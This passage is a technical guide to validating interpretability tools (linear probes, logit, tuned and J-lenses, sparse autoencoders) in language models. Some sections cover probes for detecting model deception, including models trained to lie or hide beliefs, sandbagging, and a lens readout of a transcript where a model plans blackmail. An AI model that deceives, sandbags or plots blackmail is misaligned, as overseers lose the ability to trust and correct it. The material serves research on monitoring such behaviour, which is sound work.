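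The control has to account for the specific shortcut that the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. For the France probe, a suitable control would assign each cue a random country, so that "champagne" might always be labeled "Peru".

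Low selectivity can result from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.5% accuracy on random tags for a probe that works by prompting the language model. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random tags depend only on the word, which activations usually encode, so some of the accuracy on them may reflect the activations rather than the probe's capacity to memorise.

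### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how hard the labels are to learn from the activations. They imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations, and count the bits needed to transmit the labels. In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat. The total length is

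$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \; \sum_{(h,\,y)\,\in\,\text{block } j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y \mid h)},$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the size of the first block, $B$ is the number of blocks and $p_{j-1}(y \mid h)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $j$ gives to the correct label $y$. A confident correct prediction costs almost no bits, while a confident wrong one costs many. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, the probe finds it within the first few blocks and the rest of the transmission is cheap. A probe that has to memorise each word keeps paying for new words.

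Description length gave the right answer where accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but transmitting the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of ten probe designs, but their description length was never shorter. Description length also separates trained from untrained models more clearly. In a second tagging experiment, accuracy was 97.8% on the trained first layer and 95.7% with random weights, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits. The procedure only involves training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data, so it is easy to add to an existing experiment.

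### What the words alone reveal

A selective probe can still be detecting only vocabulary. If the toxic texts in a dataset contain slurs and the others don't, a probe can learn that real pattern quickly without memorising anything. The remedy is to compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the same texts but not the activations. The usual baseline is logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, which weight each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is elsewhere.

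A word-count baseline such as TF-IDF shows how much of a probe's score requires more than word counts. It can't show that an activation holds information the text lacks, because everything in the activation is computed from the text. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, over 50 points above both chance (10%) and a probe trained on shuffled labels (10.6%). TF-IDF reached 54.6% and a probe on the model's input vectors reached 54.5%, so only about nine points could be due to the model's later layers.

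For some properties, activation probes do only slightly better than a classifier that uses words alone. On sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear, TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). The probes beat it by 0.01 to 0.03 on Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports 0.90 to 0.98 from words alone on toxicity and jailbreak detection. But *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained both kinds of classifier on synthetic conversations, and the word-based one did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets.

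*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for this comparison, which is to report the probe's peak score minus that of the strongest baseline, with always guessing the more common label counted among the baselines. This is a good default if the researcher did not use the test data to pick the peak layer. The baseline also needs to be given all the text the model has processed. *Why2Speak* found that probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the model reasoned and by much more afterwards. If the classifier was given only the prompt, the probes' larger lead after reasoning could come from conclusions the model had already written down.

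Rewriting the test texts can reveal which shortcut a probe relies on. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei et al., 2025) studied probes for harmful requests that scored above 98% on held-out texts from their training datasets. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, so the probes were responding largely to phrasing. They also reacted to single words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process.

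### Transfer to texts built differently

Researchers often don't know which shortcut to look for, so they also test the probe on datasets that someone else built differently. When Wang and colleagues did this, their probes recognised between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. Changing only the topic is not a sufficient test. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to detect lies using 12 facts from one topic (geography, science or history) transferred perfectly to the other two. But *Rift* cautions that all the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned instead. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for true answers to medical questions largely kept working when the style of language changed, but failed when moved between two collections of exam questions.

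Truth is a popular target for probes because a reliable truth probe could help expose a model that lies. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". On Llama-3.1-8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means they ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. This would happen if the probes detected whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of sentence well, but tests on affirmative sentences alone would have given no reason to prefer them.

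*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a dataset can leave it unclear what a probe tracks. In a simple game, a model learns a secret bit and should report it truthfully to an ally but report its opposite to a rival. For an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either. Such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials when tested on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had been trained with reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score did not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

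The comparison has two limits. The mixed training set was about twice as large, and the prompt stated the bit outright, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. Even so, testing on more held-out ally trials would not have exposed the problem. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same rival trials.

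Real deception is more varied than this game. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 AUROC on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. On two other datasets, the scores fell to about 0.55. In one, the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement was not what the user expected.

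Other studies also find that no single probe covers every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that one universal probe improved the AUROC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found that giving a detector access to more of the model's layers did not always help on unfamiliar types of lie.

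Cooney and colleagues ran the most demanding of these tests. In most lie-detection experiments, researchers prompt a model to lie, but the worrying case is a model that lies because of its training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied. They trained new probes for each model organism. A probe trained on honest and deceptive statements of fact had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. For a probe that reads the model's answer to the follow-up question "did you lie?", accuracy fell from 0.81 on prompted lies to 0.65 on trained ones.

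The fall to 0.52 has more than one cause. The fact-based probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. It still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer fit. The probe also did poorly when the researchers only prompted a model to hide the user's gender, so this type of lie was hard for it to detect even without training. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted version, so the training is a more likely cause of that probe's decline.

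### What a pass or a failure supports

A probe that beats its baselines and transfers is evidence that the property is linearly decodable at that layer and token position, on texts like those in the tests. A probe for France that works on trivia questions may not work on travel diaries, or on a later checkpoint of the same model. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction. Testing that requires further experiments, such as erasing the direction.

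A failed probe is even weaker evidence, because the model may represent the information in a direction the probe didn't learn. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where its AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on the sandbagging data reached 0.869 using only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, so the information was there and the original probe had learned the wrong direction. When Yoo and Skapars kept only about 14 of those directions, a probe trained on role-play alone reached 0.832. They needed labelled sandbagging examples to choose the directions, so this shows that a better probe existed, but not that anyone could have found it without such examples. Similarly, when Ying and colleagues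 trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did well on all of them, including the two where the narrower probes had failed.

A probe can also fail because it had too little training data. The emotion probe scored 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion, about four points above the word-based baseline, and 63.6% with 320. The information may also be at another token, or in a form that no linear probe can read. Before reporting that a property is absent, a researcher should at least train a new probe on the texts where the first one failed.

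### When the thing to detect is rare

Many probes are meant to work as alarms for rare events, and a good score on a balanced test set can give a false impression of how they will perform. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied how to train such probes. With one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty, adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with balanced training. They tested on sets that were half positive, which is fine for AUROC and for the share of cases caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, because neither depends on how common the cases are. The share of alarms that are correct does depend on it:

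$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)},$$

where $r$ is the share of real cases that the probe catches, $f$ is its false-alarm rate and $\pi$ is the share of texts that are real cases.

If only 1 text in 1,000 is a real case, a probe that catches 90% of cases with a 1% false alarm rate will be wrong about most of the texts it flags. Among 100,000 texts, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases and falsely flag 999 of the other 99,900 texts, so only about 8% of its 1,089 alarms would be correct. On a balanced test set, about 99% of its alarms would be correct. The probe can still be useful as a first filter, since someone who checks only the 1,089 flagged texts will find 90 of the 100 cases.

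For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. To demonstrate a rate that low by the $3/n$ rule, a researcher would need to test about 3,300 negative texts and see no false alarms.

The threshold also has to be set on the same kind of score that the probe will use. Cooney and colleagues reimplemented a well-known deception probe from 2025, which was reported to catch 96% of cases at 1% false alarms. They could match that result only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average score over all tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold set on response averages, the probe caught 73.2% of cases.

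## Validating a lens that reads activations as words

Unlike a probe, a lens needs no labels. It ranks the model's whole vocabulary for any activation, so a researcher can notice "France" near the top of the list without planning to look for it. But without labels, there is no held-out accuracy to report. To validate a lens, a researcher has to write prompts for which they already know what word should appear.

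The J-lens is a good example to follow in detail because its developers published their test prompts with the code, and other people have repeated some of the tests on open models.

### How the three lenses work

An activation from the middle of a model passes through many more layers before it affects the output. The three lenses differ in how they replace those layers.

The logit lens ignores them. It treats the activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$ as if it came from the last layer, and applies the model's final normalization and its unembedding matrix $W_U$:

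$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a forum post about GPT-2. It works if the model already stores France along the direction that makes it output "France". That is roughly true in the last layers, but earlier layers can use other directions, and then the list of words is mostly noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) says that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

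The tuned lens adds a correction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) trains a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts both to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final output. This measure of mismatch is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

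The J-lens also multiplies the activation by a matrix, but it measures that matrix instead of training it. Suppose someone changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough change, the shift is proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the shift for any direction. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over many prompts. With $f_{t'}$ for the final residual stream at position $t'$, the average is

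$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\;t,\;t' \ge t}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\frac{\partial f_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

It then applies the model's own last steps:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. Each passage requires one backward pass (which computes gradients) per activation dimension. This happens once per model, and afterwards each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer.

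Averaging over prompts is meant to remove effects that a concept has only in particular prompts. In the champagne prompt, a small push towards France should raise the score of "Paris", because the prompt asks for a capital. In a prompt about money, the same push would raise "euro". Suppose the push raises "Paris" by 5 points in one prompt out of a hundred and by nothing in the rest, but raises "France" by 1 point in all of them. On average, "Paris" gains 0.05 points and "France" gains 1, so the averaged lens reads the direction as "France". Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists invited by Anthropic to comment on the work, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method".

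Implementation differences matter when comparing a new lens with a published one. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the released code sums the effects on later positions, while the formula averages them. If the formula's average weights every pair of positions equally and all passages have the same length, the two results differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes. If the formula instead averages over the later positions separately for each starting position, the code gives more weight to early starting positions than the formula does.

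The code also skips the first 16 positions of each passage, where activations are atypical. Gurnee and colleagues tried several such variations on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made little difference. They still measured effects at the second-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy words. But skipping positions made a large difference in the failed replication on GPT-2, where skipping 32 instead of none improved the typical early-layer rank of the model's next token from about 8,300 to about 400.

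### Six sets of prompts with a known intermediate

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts, covering multi-step facts, word association, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typos. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. Each of these concepts is a single token, and the researchers chose one position per prompt at which to read the lenses.

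They scored the lenses by pass@k, the fraction of intermediates that appear among the top $k$ words in at least one layer. Suppose the best ranks of four intermediates across all layers are 1, 3, 12 and 400. Then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%. To get one number per lens, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

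The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry, where the reading position is a full stop or a line break and the next token has little relation to the intermediate.

The J-lens needs little data. Averaged over only 10 passages, it already beat both other lenses, and using 1,000 passages improved it modestly. This helps with large open models, whose backward passes take a lot of compute. Nanda reports using four passages to fit a lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, although his team did not check it thoroughly.

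Pass@k counts a hit at any layer, so it doesn't show where in the model a lens works. Nanda notes that a variant of the J-lens that measures only effects on the current position scored just slightly better than the logit lens, even though its readings in earlier layers looked better. The scores were probably close because the intermediates persist into late layers, where the logit lens also works. A validator should report the rank at each layer to reveal such differences.

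A hit can also come from association. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a list of words, the J-lens readout after "shark" alone contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Similarly, "champagne" could bring up "France" even when the question doesn't depend on the country. A simple control is to ask what champagne tastes like. If "France" ranks as high there as it does in the question about the capital, its presence in the capital question is poor evidence of an intermediate step.

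Common words can also rank high whatever the activation contains. In the GPT-2 experiments, a version of the J-lens that kept only its largest entries appeared to beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top words were commas, spaces and other filler, with only nine different top words across 60 prompts. Scoring each reading against the intermediate from a different prompt in the same set gives a baseline that reveals this problem.

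### Why the best predictor reveals the least

The ranking reverses when the lenses are tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst through most of the model, behind even the logit lens. Both results follow from how each lens's matrices are obtained.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts has the unspoken intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". As the layers progress, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but meaningless fragments before that. The tuned lens ranks "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appears lower in some of its lists.

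The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, whether or not the model has already computed that output. An activation that encodes France and a request for a capital is a good predictor of "Paris", so the trained map will rank "Paris" first even if the model hasn't yet retrieved the answer. The J-lens matrix is derived from the effects of tiny changes to activations, which Nanda argues are too small to trigger further processing such as looking up a capital. The matrix mostly measures the tendency of an activation's current contents to be output as words.

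In the early layers, the tuned lens barely uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its matrix there is close to the identity, so it leaves the activation almost unchanged. When they removed the constant vector that the lens adds, its readouts nearly matched those of the logit lens. The constant is the same for every prompt, so it can improve the average prediction without carrying any information about the particular text.

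There is a mathematical reason to expect the two approaches to be related. Suppose an activation $x$ follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and an output score $g$ depends on nothing but $x$. Then a result called Stein's lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,(x-\mu)\big].$$

The left side is the average effect of a small change, which the J-lens measures. The right side is what a linear regression of the score on the activation would find. Under these conditions, measuring effects and fitting correlations would give the same result. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* uses a similar argument to connect the J-lens to the optimal linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the two diverge. In a real model, the output also depends on activations at other positions,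 so a regression can attribute to one activation an effect that comes from another activation correlated with it.

Someone who picks a lens by how well it predicts the output will therefore pick the wrong one for finding intermediates. The tuned lens is still the right choice for estimating how early the model's final answer becomes predictable, its original purpose.

### Removing and swapping the directions

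Every lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in activation space. In the J-lens, these directions are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$. Gurnee and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model uses them.

The first test was ablation. If $v$ is the direction for "France", the edited activation is

$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{v \cdot v}\,v,$$

which has no component left along $v$. The researchers then measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the edit. On multi-step questions, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate changed the output about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. That result is open to more than one explanation, because a direction can also have a large effect by disrupting the model in general.

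Swapping is more informative because it predicts a specific new answer. Let $V$ hold the directions for "France" and "China" as its two columns. The swap is

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h,$$

where $c$ holds the amounts of the two directions in the activation and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the activation contains 5 units of France and 1 of China, it ends up with 1 of France and 5 of China, and everything outside those two directions stays as it was. The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ is necessary because the directions for two countries overlap, and simple projections would count the shared part twice. Swaps along J-lens directions produced the predicted answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions on all three Claude models tested. These are the swaps that succeeded in 54% to 70% of trials on two-step questions.

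The success rate depends heavily on the type of concept. In a separate experiment with 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Most failures occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly active before the edit, so recording that activity helps in interpreting a failed swap.

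These tests all rely on directions from the lens itself. For an independent check, Gurnee and colleagues took the probes made by averaging activations for unstated intermediate steps, and split each into a part that a few J-lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. Across 90 questions, swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-lens part at its original values, the success rate fell to 6%. At least for questions like these, the J-lens therefore captures most of the causally important part of a representation found without it.

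A swap might succeed only because the direction for "France" contains some of the direction for "Paris", so that exchanging countries also exchanges capitals. If so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should take effect at the same depth. On Claude, swaps of the intermediate step, such as the country, took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has the answer.

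### Replications on open models

Nanda's review, which Anthropic commissioned, includes the most extensive replication. His team used 25 passages to fit a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B and wrote new prompts suited to that model's abilities. As baselines, they also read or swapped the final answer and the Chinese word for the intermediate.

The multilingual tests replicated for both reading and swapping, and so did the typo tests. The poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate. Nanda considers experimenter error or the weaker model plausible causes, but the review doesn't establish which. The association scores looked poor, but he counts that test as a success because the team's prompts allowed only one correct word and, in the examples the team inspected, related words ranked much higher than others. That judgement is reasonable, but the team made it after seeing the scores, so a replication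 with criteria fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

On multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better. For the champagne question, exchanging "Paris" for "Beijing" would change the output more than exchanging "France" for "China". Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. They included pairs such as France and Paris, where the direction for Paris may be the sum of a general French direction and a "capital city" direction. The model could then work out "French" and "capital city" in parallel and add them, without identifying the country and looking up its capital.

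A swap from France to China would change the answer under this account too, because it replaces French with Chinese. The success rate of intermediate swaps alone therefore shows only that the direction influences the answer, not that the model reasons in two steps. Evidence for two steps has to come from comparing intermediate swaps with answer swaps at each layer, and on Qwen the result was the opposite of what two-step reasoning predicts. This objection doesn't apply to the Claude result, because the researchers made that comparison and found that the intermediate took effect first.

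Arithmetic would be a cleaner test, because 21 is not closely associated with 49 the way France is with Paris. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens on Claude Opus 4.5 ranked 21 first, then 42 and finally 49 as the layers progressed, and activation patching confirmed that order. But arithmetic is one of the tests that failed on Qwen, so for now this evidence comes from a model whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

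Other replications used much smaller models. *The Jacobian lens*, a page on a personal tutorial site, ran the original six prompt sets on Qwen3.5-0.8B. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six, scoring 0.78 against 0.43 on typos. This result supports the claim about reading but doesn't test whether the model uses the directions.

One person, working on a desktop and free cloud accounts, did test swaps and reported the results in a forum post. They used the official code to fit lenses to two sizes of GPT-2 and three small Qwen3 models, and set the pass criteria beforehand. Swaps succeeded on 38% to 49% of the two-step questions that the Qwen3 models answered correctly, but on none of the 22 that the GPT-2 models answered correctly, although the intermediate step was often readable. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since an exact calculation puts GPT-2's true success rate below about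 13%. But the GPT-2 models got only 22 of 180 attempts right, and they may have done so through word association, with no intermediate step to swap. The post reports no answer swaps, so Nanda's objection also applies to the Qwen3 results.

The failed replication on GPT-2 is weaker evidence against the J-lens than its title suggests. Its main test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens lost to the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smaller model, but it also loses that comparison on Claude. The J-lens lost by a wide margin on a second test too, which used tokens one to five places ahead. That result is more troubling because the J-lens matrix includes effects on later positions. The replication did not use prompts with known intermediates, so it doesn't show whether the J-lens would find them in GPT-2.

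Both forum posts are by individuals, and their results come from small samples or a single model family. But the posts agree that GPT-2 is a poor model for trying the J-lens. A validator who wants a positive control should use a recent model and choose multi-step questions that it reliably answers.

### What a list of words leaves out

The basic J-lens can only show single tokens, so longer words appear as fragments. On a transcript in which a model plans blackmail, it showed "black" and "ext", and on a question that depends on photosynthesis, it showed "phot". Its success at both reading and swapping intermediates dropped sharply as they grew from one token to several. Before treating a missing word as a negative result, a researcher should check whether the model's tokenizer encodes the word as a single token.

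What a lens can find therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's team found these in J-lens readouts of ambiguous sentences. An English-centred model might represent the same thing but have no token that shows it.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a partial solution called the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote passages that stop just before the word would naturally occur. The word's direction is the average activation at the end of those passages, adjusted for what activations have in common. This lens worked about equally well for intermediates of one to four tokens. Swapping its direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer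 too early.

A word list also doesn't show how the concepts are related. A readout with "France", "Italy", "capital" and "wine" could come from a question about the capital of France or one about Italian wine. Swaps can test some of these relations, one at a time.

In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either the early layers don't hold the kind of content the lens is meant to read, or they hold it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't read because the final layer is so far away. An experiment that didn't use the lens gives some support to the first explanation. The researchers fed Sonnet 4.5 blends of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly as they changed the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. J-lens readouts become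 meaningful at the same depth. This shows that something changes in the model there, but it doesn't rule out unread content in earlier layers. Barez and colleagues add that the last layers are also uninformative, because readouts there converge on the model's output.

Even in the middle layers, the J-lens directions active at any one time account for at most 10% of the activation's variance, so the lens misses much of the activation. Averaging also makes the lens favour some directions over others. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens preferentially finds directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. It can therefore miss a direction that matters only in one kind of situation.

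*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) documents a case in which the J-lens would not have shown the content that drove a model's decision. In the paper's task, an intervention on the activations reduced the model's acceptance rate from 47% to zero. Swapping only the part that J-lens directions could reconstruct left the rate at 45% to 47%, even with 200 directions. Swapping only the remainder reproduced the whole effect.

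The largest gap in the validation is that nobody has measured false positives. Pass@k measures how often the lens finds a word that should be there, but not how often the other words in the list reflect anything in the model. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readouts make no sense to them, but they have not counted how many. Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens more for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

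In one of the original experiments, the model copied a sentence while the researchers checked whether an unrelated concept, such as citrus fruits, reached the top of the lens's list. Without any instruction about the concept, it almost never did. The false-positive rate is therefore low for a single word chosen beforehand and counted only if it tops the list. But mentioning the concept in the prompt put it at the top nearly as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. So when the lens shows a word that is also in the prompt, this is weak evidence about what the model is doing with that word.

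The risk is much higher for someone who browses the readouts for anything interesting. A 100-token prompt read at 25 layers with ten words each produces 25,000 entries, and a few of them will fit almost any interpretation. A fairer test would mix readouts from the prompt of interest with readouts from similar prompts that lack the suspected content, then ask people who don't know which is which to pick out those from the prompt of interest.

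Seeing the same word at many layers is not enough to confirm a lens's reading. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens to translate a fine-tune's weight changes into words, hoping some would name a hidden behaviour. The J-lens gave the target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the rank once they combined the layers, because the same unrelated words also rose in many of them.

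They got better results with the J++-lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement of the J-lens. It ranked the target word higher than the J-lens did in 11 of the 12 settings. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and combines the averages with weights that can be negative. It also changes the backward pass to reduce noise. The weights for combining the averages are fitted to questions with known intermediates, which makes validation harder because any test on such questions has to use ones left out of the fitting.

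## Validating sparse autoencoders and other feature dictionaries

Unlike a basic lens, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own units from the activations, so it can have a feature for French wine regions even though no single token names them. These features come without labels, which have to be added separately. An SAE can therefore mislead if its features describe the activation poorly or if the labels are inaccurate.

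### How an SAE splits up an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature values $z$, and a decoder, which turns those values into an approximation $\hat h$ of the activation:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value, then adds the results and a constant. Dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose activations each have 2,304 numbers.

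Training adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops this penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest feature values for each activation.

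Suppose activations had two numbers and the dictionary had three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could reconstruct the activation (1.3, 1.5) exactly by giving the first two features the values 1.3 and 1.5. It could also use the third feature alone, with a value of 1.98, which gives (1.19, 1.58) and a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.28 for the first reconstruction and about 0.22 for the second, so training favours the second.

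The model may still have built the activation from the first two features. SAEs rely on the assumption that only a few features are active at once. If that is true, sparsity helps identify which combination produced an activation, as Anthropic argued in its early work on the method.

### Where the labels come from

Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. For each feature, EleutherAI's open-source pipeline gives the model texts that activate the feature, the strength of each activation, and the tokens that the feature's direction promotes according to the logit lens. The model then writes an explanation. Labels are often based on the activating texts alone. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposes describing features by their effect on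 the output instead, because the texts that activate a feature don't show what it does in the model.

The texts with the highest activations are also a narrow sample. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a Gemma-2-9B feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. The French phrase did not activate the feature at all. Another feature was labeled as representing the names of researchers and scientific authors, yet it identified Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989.

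Attention heads have the same problem. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic tool for inspecting them, reports that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Earlier work had identified one head as measuring the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connected the two tokens of years such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Another head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly contained such a question. It seemed to help the model repeat relevant content of many kinds.

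Even examples from broad data can suggest the wrong rule. Those for the first head suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only up to 1986.

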